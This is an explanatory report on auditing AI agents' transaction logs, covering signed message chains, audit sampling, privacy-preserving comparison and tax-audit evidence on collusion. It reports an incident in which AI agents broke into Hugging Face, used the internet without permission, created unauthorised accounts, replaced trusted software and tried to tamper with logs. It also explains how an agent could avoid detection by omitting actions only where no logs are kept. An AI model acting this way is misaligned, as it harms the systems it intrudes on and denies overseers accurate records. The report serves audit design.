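#### Settling the four amounts

Suppose one of the four is an order that A logged as 20 filters and B logged as 200. The auditor writes out both versions of the order, including its one-time number, and hashes each, then checks which version A signed when it placed the order and which B signed in its receipt.

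| A's signature matches | B's receipt matches | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | A's log is wrong |
| 20 | 20 | B's log is wrong |
| 200 | 20 | Each firm's log contradicts its own signature |
| 20 | 200 | Undecided, because each signature supports only its signer's log |

The last case should not arise if the firms check each other's signatures at the time. B would refuse to log an order for 200 without A's signature on that amount, and A would reject a receipt with the wrong digest. A firm that postpones these checks until a dispute may have no useful evidence.

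### Orders that neither firm logged

Comparing the logs reveals an order only if at least one firm logged it. Together, the two logs contain 1,013 different orders, and there may have been others that neither firm logged. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They use a method called capture-recapture, in which they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

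For the orders, the auditor starts with those that A logged. B logged 990 of them and missed 10, so B missed 10 orders for every 990 it caught. If B was equally likely to miss an order whether or not A had logged it, the same ratio applies to the orders that A missed. B caught 13 of those, so the estimated number it missed is

$$\hat{n}_0 = \frac{10 \times 13}{990} \approx 0.13$$

This estimate is an original calculation for this example. An expected number of 0.13 means roughly one chance in eight that at least one order is missing from both logs. The estimate assumes that all 23 unmatched orders are real. If the 4 undecided orders were invented, it would fall to $7 \times 12 / 990$, or about 0.08.

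The result is reassuring only if the two firms omit orders independently, and the logs cannot show whether they do. A network failure might stop both firms from logging during the same ten minutes. The agent might also place some orders through an old web form that neither log covers. To allow for such links, the auditor can multiply the estimate by a factor $\theta$, which compares B's odds of missing an order that A missed with its odds of missing one that A logged:

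$$\hat{n}_0 = \theta \times \frac{10 \times 13}{990}$$

Independence means that $\theta$ is 1. If $\theta$ were 50, the estimate would be between 6 and 7 orders missing from both logs. The auditor cannot calculate $\theta$ from the two logs, because the calculation requires the actual number missing from both. If A and B agreed to leave out another 100 orders, the logs would still have 990 matches, 10 orders only in A's and 13 only in B's, and the basic estimate would still be 0.13.

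## Cross-checking among several AI services

An order that is missing from both A's log and B's may still appear in another firm's records. Suppose B had no motors in stock at 09:52, so to fill A's order, its agent bought 60 from the agent of firm C, a manufacturer. C's log then contains a sale of 60 motors to B but no reference to A, so an auditor could connect the sale to A's agent only if the messages linked the two orders.

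### An identifier and a signed reference

A's agent can give the task an identifier, $T$, which every agent copies into its later messages about that task. Each message can also include the hash of the message that prompted it, and the sender signs both. If $x_1$ is A's order to B and $x_2$ is B's order to C, the two messages are

$$m_1 = \text{Sign}_A(T,\ \text{none},\ x_1) \qquad\qquad m_2 = \text{Sign}_B(T,\ H(m_1),\ x_2)$$

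The auditor asks C for every record marked $T$ and finds $m_2$. If anyone has kept a copy of $m_1$, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the reference in $m_2$. A match shows that B had at least the hash of A's order when it signed its own order, so A's order came first. B can no longer claim that it never heard from A, even if B's log is empty.

If both A and B have lost $m_1$, the auditor cannot look up the message that the reference points to. The auditor knows that B attributed its order to an earlier message, but not who sent that message. B can prevent this by forwarding $m_1$, or some other permission that A has signed, to C.

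The identifier helps the auditor find records but proves little, because anyone who sees $T$ can copy it. B signed the reference, so it cannot easily disown it, but B could still cite A's order while buying motors for somebody else.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a system of this sort for agents on the internet. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

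In this design the user's software, the agents and the services each record their own part. The records cover what the user asked for or approved, what each agent did, what authority one agent passed to another, and how permissions changed. Each record includes the task's identifier, a reference to the previous event, and the names of the agent that acted and the person it acted for. A service records the request as it received it, "not as reported by the Agent", so C would be a second writer for B's order. The auditor, rather than a central body, joins the records afterwards using the shared identifiers.

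A signed version of the list of everyone in the chain stays in the access token that an agent presents to a service, and a plain version travels with the messages and goes into the logs. The plain version is easier to handle, but B could change it. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method for reconciling the two to a later specification.

The draft, dated 7 September 2026, is an individual submission to the IETF. It uses placeholder field names and includes no test results. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request to form a working group on the subject, lists both authors among its proponents.

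### How the trail breaks

Each reference points to an earlier order. C's record refers to B's order, and B's order refers to A's, but A's order can't mention C because nobody had contacted C when A signed it. An auditor who starts from A's order therefore has to know which other firms to ask. B's record of the work it passed on should name them, but B writes that record itself and could leave them out.

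| What B does | What the auditor finds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the identifier and the reference | An order for 60 motors, linked to A's | Whether B really bought them for A |
| Drops both | An ordinary order from B for 60 motors | Whether it had anything to do with A |
| Buys 40 from C and 20 from firm D, and links both | Two orders that add up to 60, if the auditor asks both firms | Whether B really bought them for A |
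| Links only the order to C | An order for 40 | Whether the other 20 came from B's stock or another supplier |
| Combines A's order with nine other customers' | One large order with up to ten references | Which motors were for A |

If B drops the identifier, a search for $T$ at firm C returns nothing, just as it would if B had filled the order from its own warehouse. The auditor can try to match the orders by item, quantity and time instead, which might work for 60 unusual motors on a quiet morning but not for gloves that B orders every hour.

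C could refuse any request that arrives without a reference. This would expose software that loses references by mistake, but B could get around the rule by presenting the order as a purchase for its own stock.

A long chain can easily lose the identifier even when every agent is honest. If, for illustration, each agent had a 90% chance of passing it on, independently of the others, the identifier would survive five hand-offs only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

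B may also have a good reason to drop the identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the identifier reveals a job's existence and rough size to every firm that handles the job, and that the chain shows who took part earlier. They suggest that a firm could replace the chain with a meaningless code before sending a request outside, and keep the key to the code in its own records. The auditor could then trace C's records back to A only with B's help.

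Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of all the operators colluding.

### Messages that must cite earlier ones

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply signed references to groups of agents that control machines, and use the resulting record to work out who was responsible for an accident. Each message has five parts,

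$$m = (a,\ \pi,\ \mathcal{C},\ \varphi,\ \sigma)$$

where $a$ is the author, $\pi$ the content, $\mathcal{C}$ the hashes of the messages it acts on, $\varphi$ the effect the author expects, and $\sigma$ the signature. One message can cite several others, so this format could represent B's combined order.

The messages pass through a shared channel that rejects any command without a citation. Recipients co-sign a receipt for each delivery. At regular intervals a recorder publishes a Merkle root of the latest messages, which protects them from then on, as a checkpoint does. Any citation of a message or receipt for it also contains the message's hash, so the auditor can tell if someone has deleted the message.

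After an accident, the software follows the citations backwards and discards commands whose effects never reached the accident. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented it. For a set $X^*$, and a set $W^*$ of other messages that the calculation holds fixed, each author in $X^*$ gets the score

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|}$$

If two agents each told a robot to speed up, and either command alone would have caused the crash, the auditor has to remove both commands to prevent it, so each agent gets a score of one half. Before reporting the result, the software confirms it by re-running the events without the suspected messages.

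#### Tests of responsibility

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model agents that worked together on school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, another agent combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They used three sets of 480 cases, some with planted faults. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true responsibility scores, so zero is perfect.

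| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which divide blame among all the agents | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita because the "true" scores follow Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility, under which an agent that fails in its duty to catch a solver's mistake shares the blame. In 138 of the 145 harmful incidents they report, a solver and the agent that combined the answers were both responsible, so a method that names one culprit could not score well. When Du and Chen removed the rules about duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408, no better than that of the method that removes one message at a time. On 184 ordinary logs that Audita could not re-run, a reduced version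 of it named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges.

They also simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Audita made no errors on the main scenarios, and it blamed nobody in 300 accidents that no agent had caused, whereas the language-model judges always named someone. The true scores again came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, though separate code computed them. The perfect result is therefore good evidence that the software computes what it should, but it gives little reason to think that courts or insurers would agree with it.

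#### Tests of the record

The tests of forged and missing messages are more relevant to logs. Du and Chen planted forgeries in the signed record and in an unsigned copy with the same text. The forgeries did not change the verdict from the signed record, but with the unsigned copy they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests.

They also deleted messages in 450 tests. Audita flagged every deletion and identified the missing message's author. It reported a range of scores instead of a single one, and the range always contained the true score. For example, if someone deleted one of the two speed-up commands, the score for the other command's author would change from one half to a range between one half and one.

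Audita could not detect messages sent outside the channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside it, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility. It did not assign too much blame to any agent in any of 1,200 simulations. Its guarantee that it can clear an agent completely assumes that agents do not coordinate outside the channel.

Agents can also mislead the auditor with properly signed messages. In 600 incidents, an attacker made an innocent agent a genuine cause of the accident. Sometimes the attacker did harm only after seeing a particular message from the innocent agent, and cited that message. Audita reported each innocent agent as involved but not culpable, because the agent had broken no rule.

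Du and Chen also use "omission" in a different sense, to mean a supervisor's failure to send a required stop command. Audita can detect this because a registered rule sets when the command is due. An auditor has no such rule to show that A's agent was due to order motors at 09:52.

Firms A, B and C would have to agree on a shared channel and on who would run the recorder. Du and Chen suggest that the operator, the vendors and an insurer could co-sign each sealed batch, so that none of them could rewrite it alone. Recording takes little space, at 393 bytes per signed message. So far, Du and Chen have tried Audita only on simulated incidents and test problems, not on physical robots or working commercial systems.

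### Comparing records without revealing them

The firms may not want to show one another their orders. If A saw C's records, for example, it would learn what B pays for motors. B and C can compare their digests of $m_2$ without sending the text.

This doesn't work directly between A and C, because A's order to B and B's order to C are different messages with different digests. A and C have to compare something that appears in both orders, such as the identifier $T$ or the digest of A's order, which B copied into its own order.

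#### What a digest can leak

A digest hides a message only if nobody can guess the message. Suppose a competitor obtains the digest of A's order to B, which states only an item and a quantity. If B's catalogue has 5,000 items and customers order up to 1,000 of each, there are 5 million possible orders. An ordinary laptop can hash them all within seconds, and the one whose digest matches is A's order. Even without guessing, the competitor can see when A repeats an order, because identical orders have identical digests.

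The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each message before hashing it. The one-time number in A's orders can serve this purpose if it is random, but not if it counts up from 1. Anyone who received the order can still recompute the digest, but an outsider would have to guess the random number as well as the order's contents.

The firms can also hash each field separately, with its own random number. C can then show an auditor the quantity and its random number without revealing the price, and the auditor can check them against the digest.

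Digests still reveal how many records there are and when they appeared. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a record in a public log shows that an interaction took place around that time, even if the log holds only a digest. They suggest encrypting the shared identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier with each service when nobody needs to link the records.

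#### Finding the identifiers two firms share

A technique called private set intersection lets A and C find out which identifiers they have in common without exchanging their lists. In one version, they use a hash function to turn each identifier into a number in a mathematical system where raising a number to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is not feasible. A chooses a secret power $a$, and C chooses another, $c$.

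1. A sends C the value $H(T)^a$ for each of its identifiers.
2. C raises each value to the power $c$ and returns the results in the same order.
3. C sends A the value $H(T')^c$ for each of its own identifiers.
4. A raises these to the power $a$ and looks for matches, since

$$\big(H(T)^a\big)^c = \big(H(T')^c\big)^a \quad \text{when } T = T'$$

A learns which of its identifiers C also has, and how long C's list is. It can't read C's other identifiers. A could test guesses by adding them to its own list, but C would see that list grow. The method compares only the lists the firms supply, so it can't reveal an order that C leaves out.

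*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a different approach to requests for confidential data. For example, police who want telephone records add each request to a shared log, and the telephone company answers only requests it finds there. Outsiders can't link the entries to one another, but the people concerned can find requests about themselves. One prototype can prove that the log has no entry under a given key, which an ordinary search can't do.

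For the motors, C would fill an order only if the order's identifier was already in the shared log. As long as C enforced this rule, B could no longer leave the identifier out.

### How much a partial comparison catches

Auditors will rarely be able to compare every record at every service. Suppose that A's log omits an action, and that the service at the other end logged it with probability $q$. The auditor compares a random share $s$ of the service's records with A's log. The chance of catching that omission is then $qs$. If A's log omits $k$ actions, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is

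$$P = 1 - (1 - qs)^k$$

This formula and the figures below are original calculations, not measurements. They assume that services log 60% of actions, so $q = 0.6$.

| Omitted actions | Auditor compares 10% of records | Auditor compares 50% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 46% | 97% |
| 50 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

An auditor who checks a small sample will therefore probably detect an agent that often omits actions, but could easily miss a single serious omission. The sample would also reveal only a few of the missing actions. If there were 50 omissions and the auditor sampled 10%, the auditor would expect to find three. Those three would justify a full comparison, but they would not identify the other 47.

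The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose six services in ten log everything and the other four log nothing. The average is still 60%, and an agent that omits actions at random runs the same 95% risk of detection over fifty omissions. But an agent that omits only actions at the four services without logs runs no risk, because $q$ is zero there. A published list of the services that keep logs would help such an agent avoid them.

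How the auditor picks the sample also matters. Suppose the auditor chooses one service in ten and compares all the records of each chosen service. If all fifty omissions were at a single service, the auditor would catch them only if they chose that service and it had kept a log. The chance of that is 6%, the same as for one omission. Spreading the sample across all the services avoids this problem. The auditor should also draw the sample after the actions have taken place, so that nobody knows in advance which records will be compared.

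### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the two firms had to match their records without a shared identifier. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs in its security data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes how the company used language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used them to build a timeline, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Commercial models refused to process the log because it contained attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the log's contents in-house. The disclosure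 doesn't identify the systems that wrote the log.

Hugging Face could therefore describe what the intruder had done and tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but it did not know which model the agents used.

OpenAI had records of its own agents' behaviour from well before the attack. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
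|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages in an internal software store and using the internet without permission | The test programme continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected network scanning, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found an unauthorised account and other changes in the software store | It took the store offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
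| 16 July | Hugging Face published its disclosure | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated but did not yet see a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two firms found matching evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |

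The match came from traces the agents had left. They had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

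Nobody had designed these traces to link the two firms' records, and an intruder that hid its activity better might not have left them. A shared identifier would probably not have helped, since agents breaking into a system have no reason to pass one on. Hugging Face's evidence was valuable because it came from the system being attacked and did not depend on the agents' cooperation.

The attack involved thousands of actions, and Hugging Face had recorded many of them, but $s$ in the formula above was zero until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The firms were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about damage to its own data and had not yet connected the attack with its agents. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

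Some of the conclusions still rest on one firm's records. For example, OpenAI reports that the agents replaced a trusted piece of software in its store with their own version, and that it found no evidence of any other system running that version. This is reassuring only if the relevant logs are complete, and they may not be, because agents had held administrator rights over the store.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provide an outside check on OpenAI's account. The three investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They read the evidence independently, but OpenAI's systems had written much of it, and the agents had tried to tamper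 with the logs. They could not use Hugging Face's records to check what the agents wrote to one another inside OpenAI's test environment, because those messages never passed through Hugging Face.

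## Collusion between the parties, with evidence from tax and audit records

Comparing firm A's log with firm B's works because each firm holds the other's signature and has a reason to produce it in a dispute. If the two firms agree on a false story, neither has that reason. Suppose A wants to persuade a lender that it is busier than it is, and B is willing to help. A signs an order for 500 valves, B signs a receipt marked "shipped", and both log the exchange, but B ships nothing. Call this world $v_2$, and let $v_1$ be the world in which B really ships the valves. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the two firms' records, including the signatures. Then

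$$R_A(v_1) = R_A(v_2), \qquad R_B(v_1) = R_B(v_2)$$

so the auditor cannot tell the two worlds apart, just as when A's log was the only record. The same is true if A and B agree to leave out the 60 motors. Outside checkpoints only force the two firms to settle on their story before they commit their entries.

### Shared owners, paid signers and invented firms

If A owns B, one management controls both signing keys and both logs, so the second signature adds nothing. Two separately owned firms can also be under common control, for example if A and B rent their agents from the same hosting company, whose administrators could write to both logs. The auditor therefore needs to know who holds the keys and runs the machines, as well as who owns the firms.

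A counterparty with a separate owner may still sign a false record for money or to keep a customer. An outside firm signed false records about Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. Auditors commonly ask whoever holds a client's money to confirm the balance, which makes the holder a second writer of the record. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) describes 13 such confirmations from Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore. Between March 2016 and April 2018, one of its directors issued letters falsely stating that Citadelle held more than 1.1 billion euros for Wirecard in escrow accounts, where a third party keeps money on behalf of others.

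The court found that the director intended to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and wanted to keep a business relationship with two Wirecard executives and a businessman whose companies were Citadelle's clients. In January 2026 it sentenced the director to 10 years in prison and the businessman, who had instigated five of the letters, to six and a half years. Both said they would appeal.

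Seven more letters came from Strategic Corporate Investments, a company that the same businessman owned through a nominee. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024), the nominee received 500 dollars a month to act as sole director and shareholder and took no part in running the company. His brother, the Citadelle director, prepared the letters after Wirecard's auditors asked for confirmation. The nominee signed them at his brother's request without checking the bank account, although he was its only signatory.

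The nominee admitted to a lack of diligence but not to an intention to deceive. A service that automatically signs whatever A sends would be no better as a witness. The highest balance in the letters was 54,718,880.76 euros, exactly the total that Wirecard had paid into Strategic's account in 2014 and 2015. An auditor who compared that letter with Wirecard's payments would have found that the amounts matched, even though the money had since gone to other parties.

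A can also invent a counterparty. It could register a web address, generate a signing key and run a small program that answers orders as "firm E". This takes little time or money, and PeerReview's guarantees assume that nobody can create a false identity to escape blame. A key registry would show that someone registered E's key, but not that E has a warehouse. The auditor can check whether E existed before it started trading with A, whether it has customers unconnected with A, and whether a bank has verified its identity. A fraudster could arrange some of this in advance.

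### When two models make the same mistake

Two firms can log the same false entry without collusion. Suppose firm A's agent orders "60 motors" from firm B's catalogue, which sells them in pairs. The agents at both firms run similar language models, and both overlook the unit and log 60 individual motors, but B's warehouse ships 120. Both firms have authentic copies of the order, and their logs agree on the wrong quantity.

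In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

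| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When two models on Helm both answer a question wrong, comparing their answers would reveal the mistake about 40% of the time, versus 67% if they picked wrong answers at random. These rates do not measure how often both models are wrong. An agent writing a log entry can go wrong in more ways than a model taking a multiple-choice test, so the rates may not apply directly to logs.

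Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

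*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because an auditor would have to know in advance which model was best.

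Using another model to judge the logs has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge.

The auditor can distinguish shared error from collusion by checking who benefits and by placing test orders. Models that misread the catalogue will probably misread it in a test order too, whether or not anyone gains. Colluding firms can handle test orders correctly if they recognise them, and their false entries are likely to cluster where one of them benefits. The remedies also differ, because penalties will not stop two models from misreading a unit. Ordinary software can instead copy the quantity and unit from the order into the log, so that no model has to interpret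 them.

### Income that someone else reports

Tax authorities have compared two parties' reports for decades, on a far larger scale than anyone has tried with AI agents. For example, an employer reports an employee's wages, and the tax office checks them against the employee's own return.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

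The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply an overall evasion rate of roughly 2%.

This is strong evidence that people rarely contradict a second record that the authority already holds, but weaker evidence about collusion. If an employer and an employee agree on cash wages and neither reports them, those wages don't count as third-party-reported income, so they cannot raise the 0.3% rate. Also, no one randomly assigned which income had a second report, and wages and business profits differ in other ways that may account for part of the gap.

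### Buyers and sellers with opposed interests

Value-added tax (VAT) gives the buyer and seller opposite reasons to misreport a sale. In Chile the rate is 19%, and each firm pays tax on its sales minus its purchases. If B sells A goods for 1,000 pesos, B owes 190 pesos more and A can deduct 190, so B would like to report a lower price and A a higher one.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, distinguishes two ways to cheat on such a sale. Let $s$ be its true value, $\hat{s}$ the amount the seller reports and $\hat{c}$ the amount the buyer reports. Then

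$$\text{unilateral: } \hat{s} < \hat{c} \qquad\qquad \text{collusive: } \hat{s} = \hat{c} \neq s$$

Comparing the books exposes the first kind but not the second. Leaving the sale out of both books saves B 190 pesos but costs A a deduction of the same amount, so the firms gain nothing overall. They can gain if A sells the goods to consumers without recording those sales, because A then no longer needs the deduction. A can leave these sales out because consumers cannot deduct VAT and have little reason to ask for a receipt.

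Pomeranz ran two randomised experiments with Chile's tax authority. In the larger one, the authority sent about 102,000 firms a letter that made an audit seem more likely, while about 306,600 comparison firms received no letter. These letters raised the median VAT payment by 7.6% over the next four months. Letters about tax morale or the authority's website had no comparable effect.

The response came mostly from sales that only one party recorded. Among firms that sold to both consumers and other firms, the letters raised the share reporting higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. Pomeranz infers that firms already reported those sales more honestly because the buyer's books could expose a false report. By itself, the result would also be consistent with buyers and sellers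 having agreed to keep matching books and expecting an audit to find nothing.

The second experiment addresses collusion more directly. The authority selected 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and warned a random half that it would audit them. It later summoned all 5,600, but after administrative delays and a large earthquake it audited only 1,527. Pomeranz then compared the tax payments of the 2,829 trading partners identified in the audited firms' books.

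The share of the warned firms' suppliers paying more VAT than a year earlier rose by 4.28 percentage points, but the share of their customers doing so did not rise. If each firm had been evading on its own, word of the audit should have led both suppliers and customers to pay more. If a warned firm stopped colluding and insisted on recording its purchases, its suppliers would have to declare those sales, while its customers could claim more deductions. The difference suggests that the threat of an audit ended some collusion among these firms. But the authority had chosen them because they looked suspicious, so the result doesn't show how common collusion was in Chile as a whole.

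### What firms do when told about a mismatch

Ecuador's tax authority began systematically checking companies' tax returns against other records in 2011. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct returns that reported less revenue than the total from other sources, such as customers' purchase records, credit card sales and customs data.

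Most firms ignored the notices. Between 11% and 19% filed a correction, depending on the year of the return. Some notices never arrived. The authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice in person, which was expensive.

Firms that did raise their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of mismatch when the notice stated the authority's figure, but only 36 cents when it mentioned a mismatch without giving the amount. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. For a stated mismatch of 100,000 dollars, the average firm would therefore add about 93,000 dollars of revenue and 89,300 of costs, leaving only about 3,700 of extra profit to tax.

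Firms most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. The authority had second records for only some costs, so it could not tell whether an added cost was real without a full audit. Carrillo and colleagues consider honest mistakes unlikely to be the main explanation for the changes. More than half the notices concerned mismatches above $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue.

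Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's return before and after the notice, with no separate control group. They assumed that the firms would not otherwise have amended their returns, which is reasonable because firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns.

An auditor of AI agents can learn from the difference between 93 and 36 cents. If the auditor shows A the 60 motors in B's log, A can add exactly that many to its own log and call the omission a mistake. The auditor should therefore make A hand over its full log, or at least a checkpoint that fixes its contents, before revealing what the other records contain. The auditor should also expect A to offset any correction with entries that nobody else can check, such as one saying that it scrapped 60 motors.

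### Matching invoices and unpaid tax

In missing-trader fraud, the invoices can be entirely consistent. Trade between firms in different EU countries is free of VAT. A trader can buy phones abroad without paying VAT, resell them at home for 100,000 euros plus 20% VAT, and disappear with the 20,000 euros of VAT. The buyer has a valid invoice and deducts the same amount from its own tax bill.

Whether or not the buyer is working with the trader, both firms' records of the sale can match each other and the movement of the goods. The trader's payment to the tax office is missing. Similarly, two AI services' logs might agree on every detail of an order even though one service failed to meet an obligation to a third party, such as reporting the sale of a restricted solvent to a regulator. Comparing the logs would not reveal this unless the services were also required to log the report.

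*VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud* estimates that this fraud cost EU governments between 12.5 and 32.8 billion euros a year on average from 2010 to 2023, or between 9.3% and 24.1% of all uncollected VAT. The estimate uses mirror trade statistics, in which the exporting and importing countries each record the same flow of goods. The wide range reflects how hard it is to measure a fraud that produces orderly paperwork. In *Intra-Community VAT Fraud*, Van der Hel-van Dijk and Griffioen (2025) argue that a commonly cited figure of 50 to 60 billion euros a year is too high because the methods behind it are flawed.

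### What carries over to AI services

The tax studies support the idea that people misreport less when someone else has recorded the same event. They also support focusing audits on events with only one record, where misreporting tends to occur. Both findings probably apply to operators of AI agents, who can work out which entries an auditor could check.

A tax authority can order firms to report their transactions and fine those whose reports don't match. Chile's authority also approves and stamps numbered receipts in advance, so a firm must explain any missing number. An auditor investigating A's agent does not have these powers, and can usually read B's log only if B agrees or a contract requires it. Ecuador's experience suggests that finding a mismatch achieves little when the other side expects no penalty.

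VAT also depends on the buyer and seller having conflicting interests, which is not the case in many agent transactions. If A and B both want to hide a sale of restricted solvent, A has no tax deduction to gain by insisting on a record. A contract could give both firms a reason to keep one. For example, B's bank might release payment only after receiving A's signed order, and A might be able to return faulty goods only with B's signed receipt. Each firm would then give up something by keeping the sale off the record, though perhaps less than the sale was worth to them.

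Software makes records easier to compare. At the time of Pomeranz's study, most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that the tax authority could compare only during an audit, whereas an auditor's program can match every entry in two agents' logs. But software also makes collusion easier, because a scheme between two automated services may involve only a few people who could report it. Pomeranz cites a theory that large firms evade less tax because more employees could report them, and small firms did respond more strongly to her letters. By one estimate, however, almost two-thirds of that difference arose because small firms make a larger share of their sales to consumers.

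### Records made where the effect lands

The auditor can look for a third record wherever an order should have had an effect, such as at the bank that handles the payment, the carrier that delivers the goods, or the mail gateway that relays any emails. If A and B lie about an order, they must either make these records fit their story or recruit whoever keeps them.

| Third record | To support the invented valves, A and B must | To hide the motors, A and B must |
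|---|---|---|
| Bank | Send a real payment and return the money by another route | Pay through an account the auditor does not know about |
| Carrier | Ship a parcel of a plausible size and weight | Use their own van |
| Mail gateway | Send real emails about the order | Use a channel that bypasses the gateway |

Inventing an order is harder to sustain than hiding one, because A and B have to create evidence in several places. To hide the motors, they only need routes that nobody records. The auditor can make hiding harder by collecting third-party records of everything A and B exchange in a period, then searching both logs for each payment or delivery.

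The auditor must get the third record directly from whoever made it. Wirecard's false confirmations came from firms that claimed to hold the money, and a statement sent directly by Strategic's bank should have shown that the money was gone. To get past that check, the colluders would have had to involve someone at the bank, forge the statement on its way to the auditor, or put real money into the account by the balance date.

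A third record is also limited to what its keeper can observe. A carrier may weigh a box without opening it, and a bank may know the amount of a payment but not the reason for it.

### Quantities that must balance

Goods and money cannot appear from nowhere, so an auditor can check whether the logged quantities add up:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{used or sold} = \text{closing stock}$$

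Suppose A started the month with 120 motors, logged no deliveries and used 45, so it should have 75 left. If the auditor counts 135, the extra 60 suggest an unlogged delivery, even if A and B both left it out. Suppose A also started with 3 valves, logged 500 received and used none, so it should have 503. If the auditor finds only 3 on the shelf, that is a reason to doubt both firms' records.

To pass the check, A has to falsify another quantity. It could hide the extra motors in a second building, or claim that it used the valves to build pumps. If each pump needs two valves, A must account for 250 pumps, either in its storeroom or in sales to customers, who may have their own records. A has to keep falsifying quantities until it reaches a point where nobody keeps a second record. In Chile, that point was often the sale to a consumer, and in Ecuador it was administrative costs. The auditor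 should therefore pay particular attention to entries for waste, samples, internal use and cash sales.

B could also lend A 500 valves for the day of the count, so the auditor should count both storerooms at the same time. Errors can cancel out too. If A received 60 unlogged motors and an employee stole 60, the stock would still match the log.

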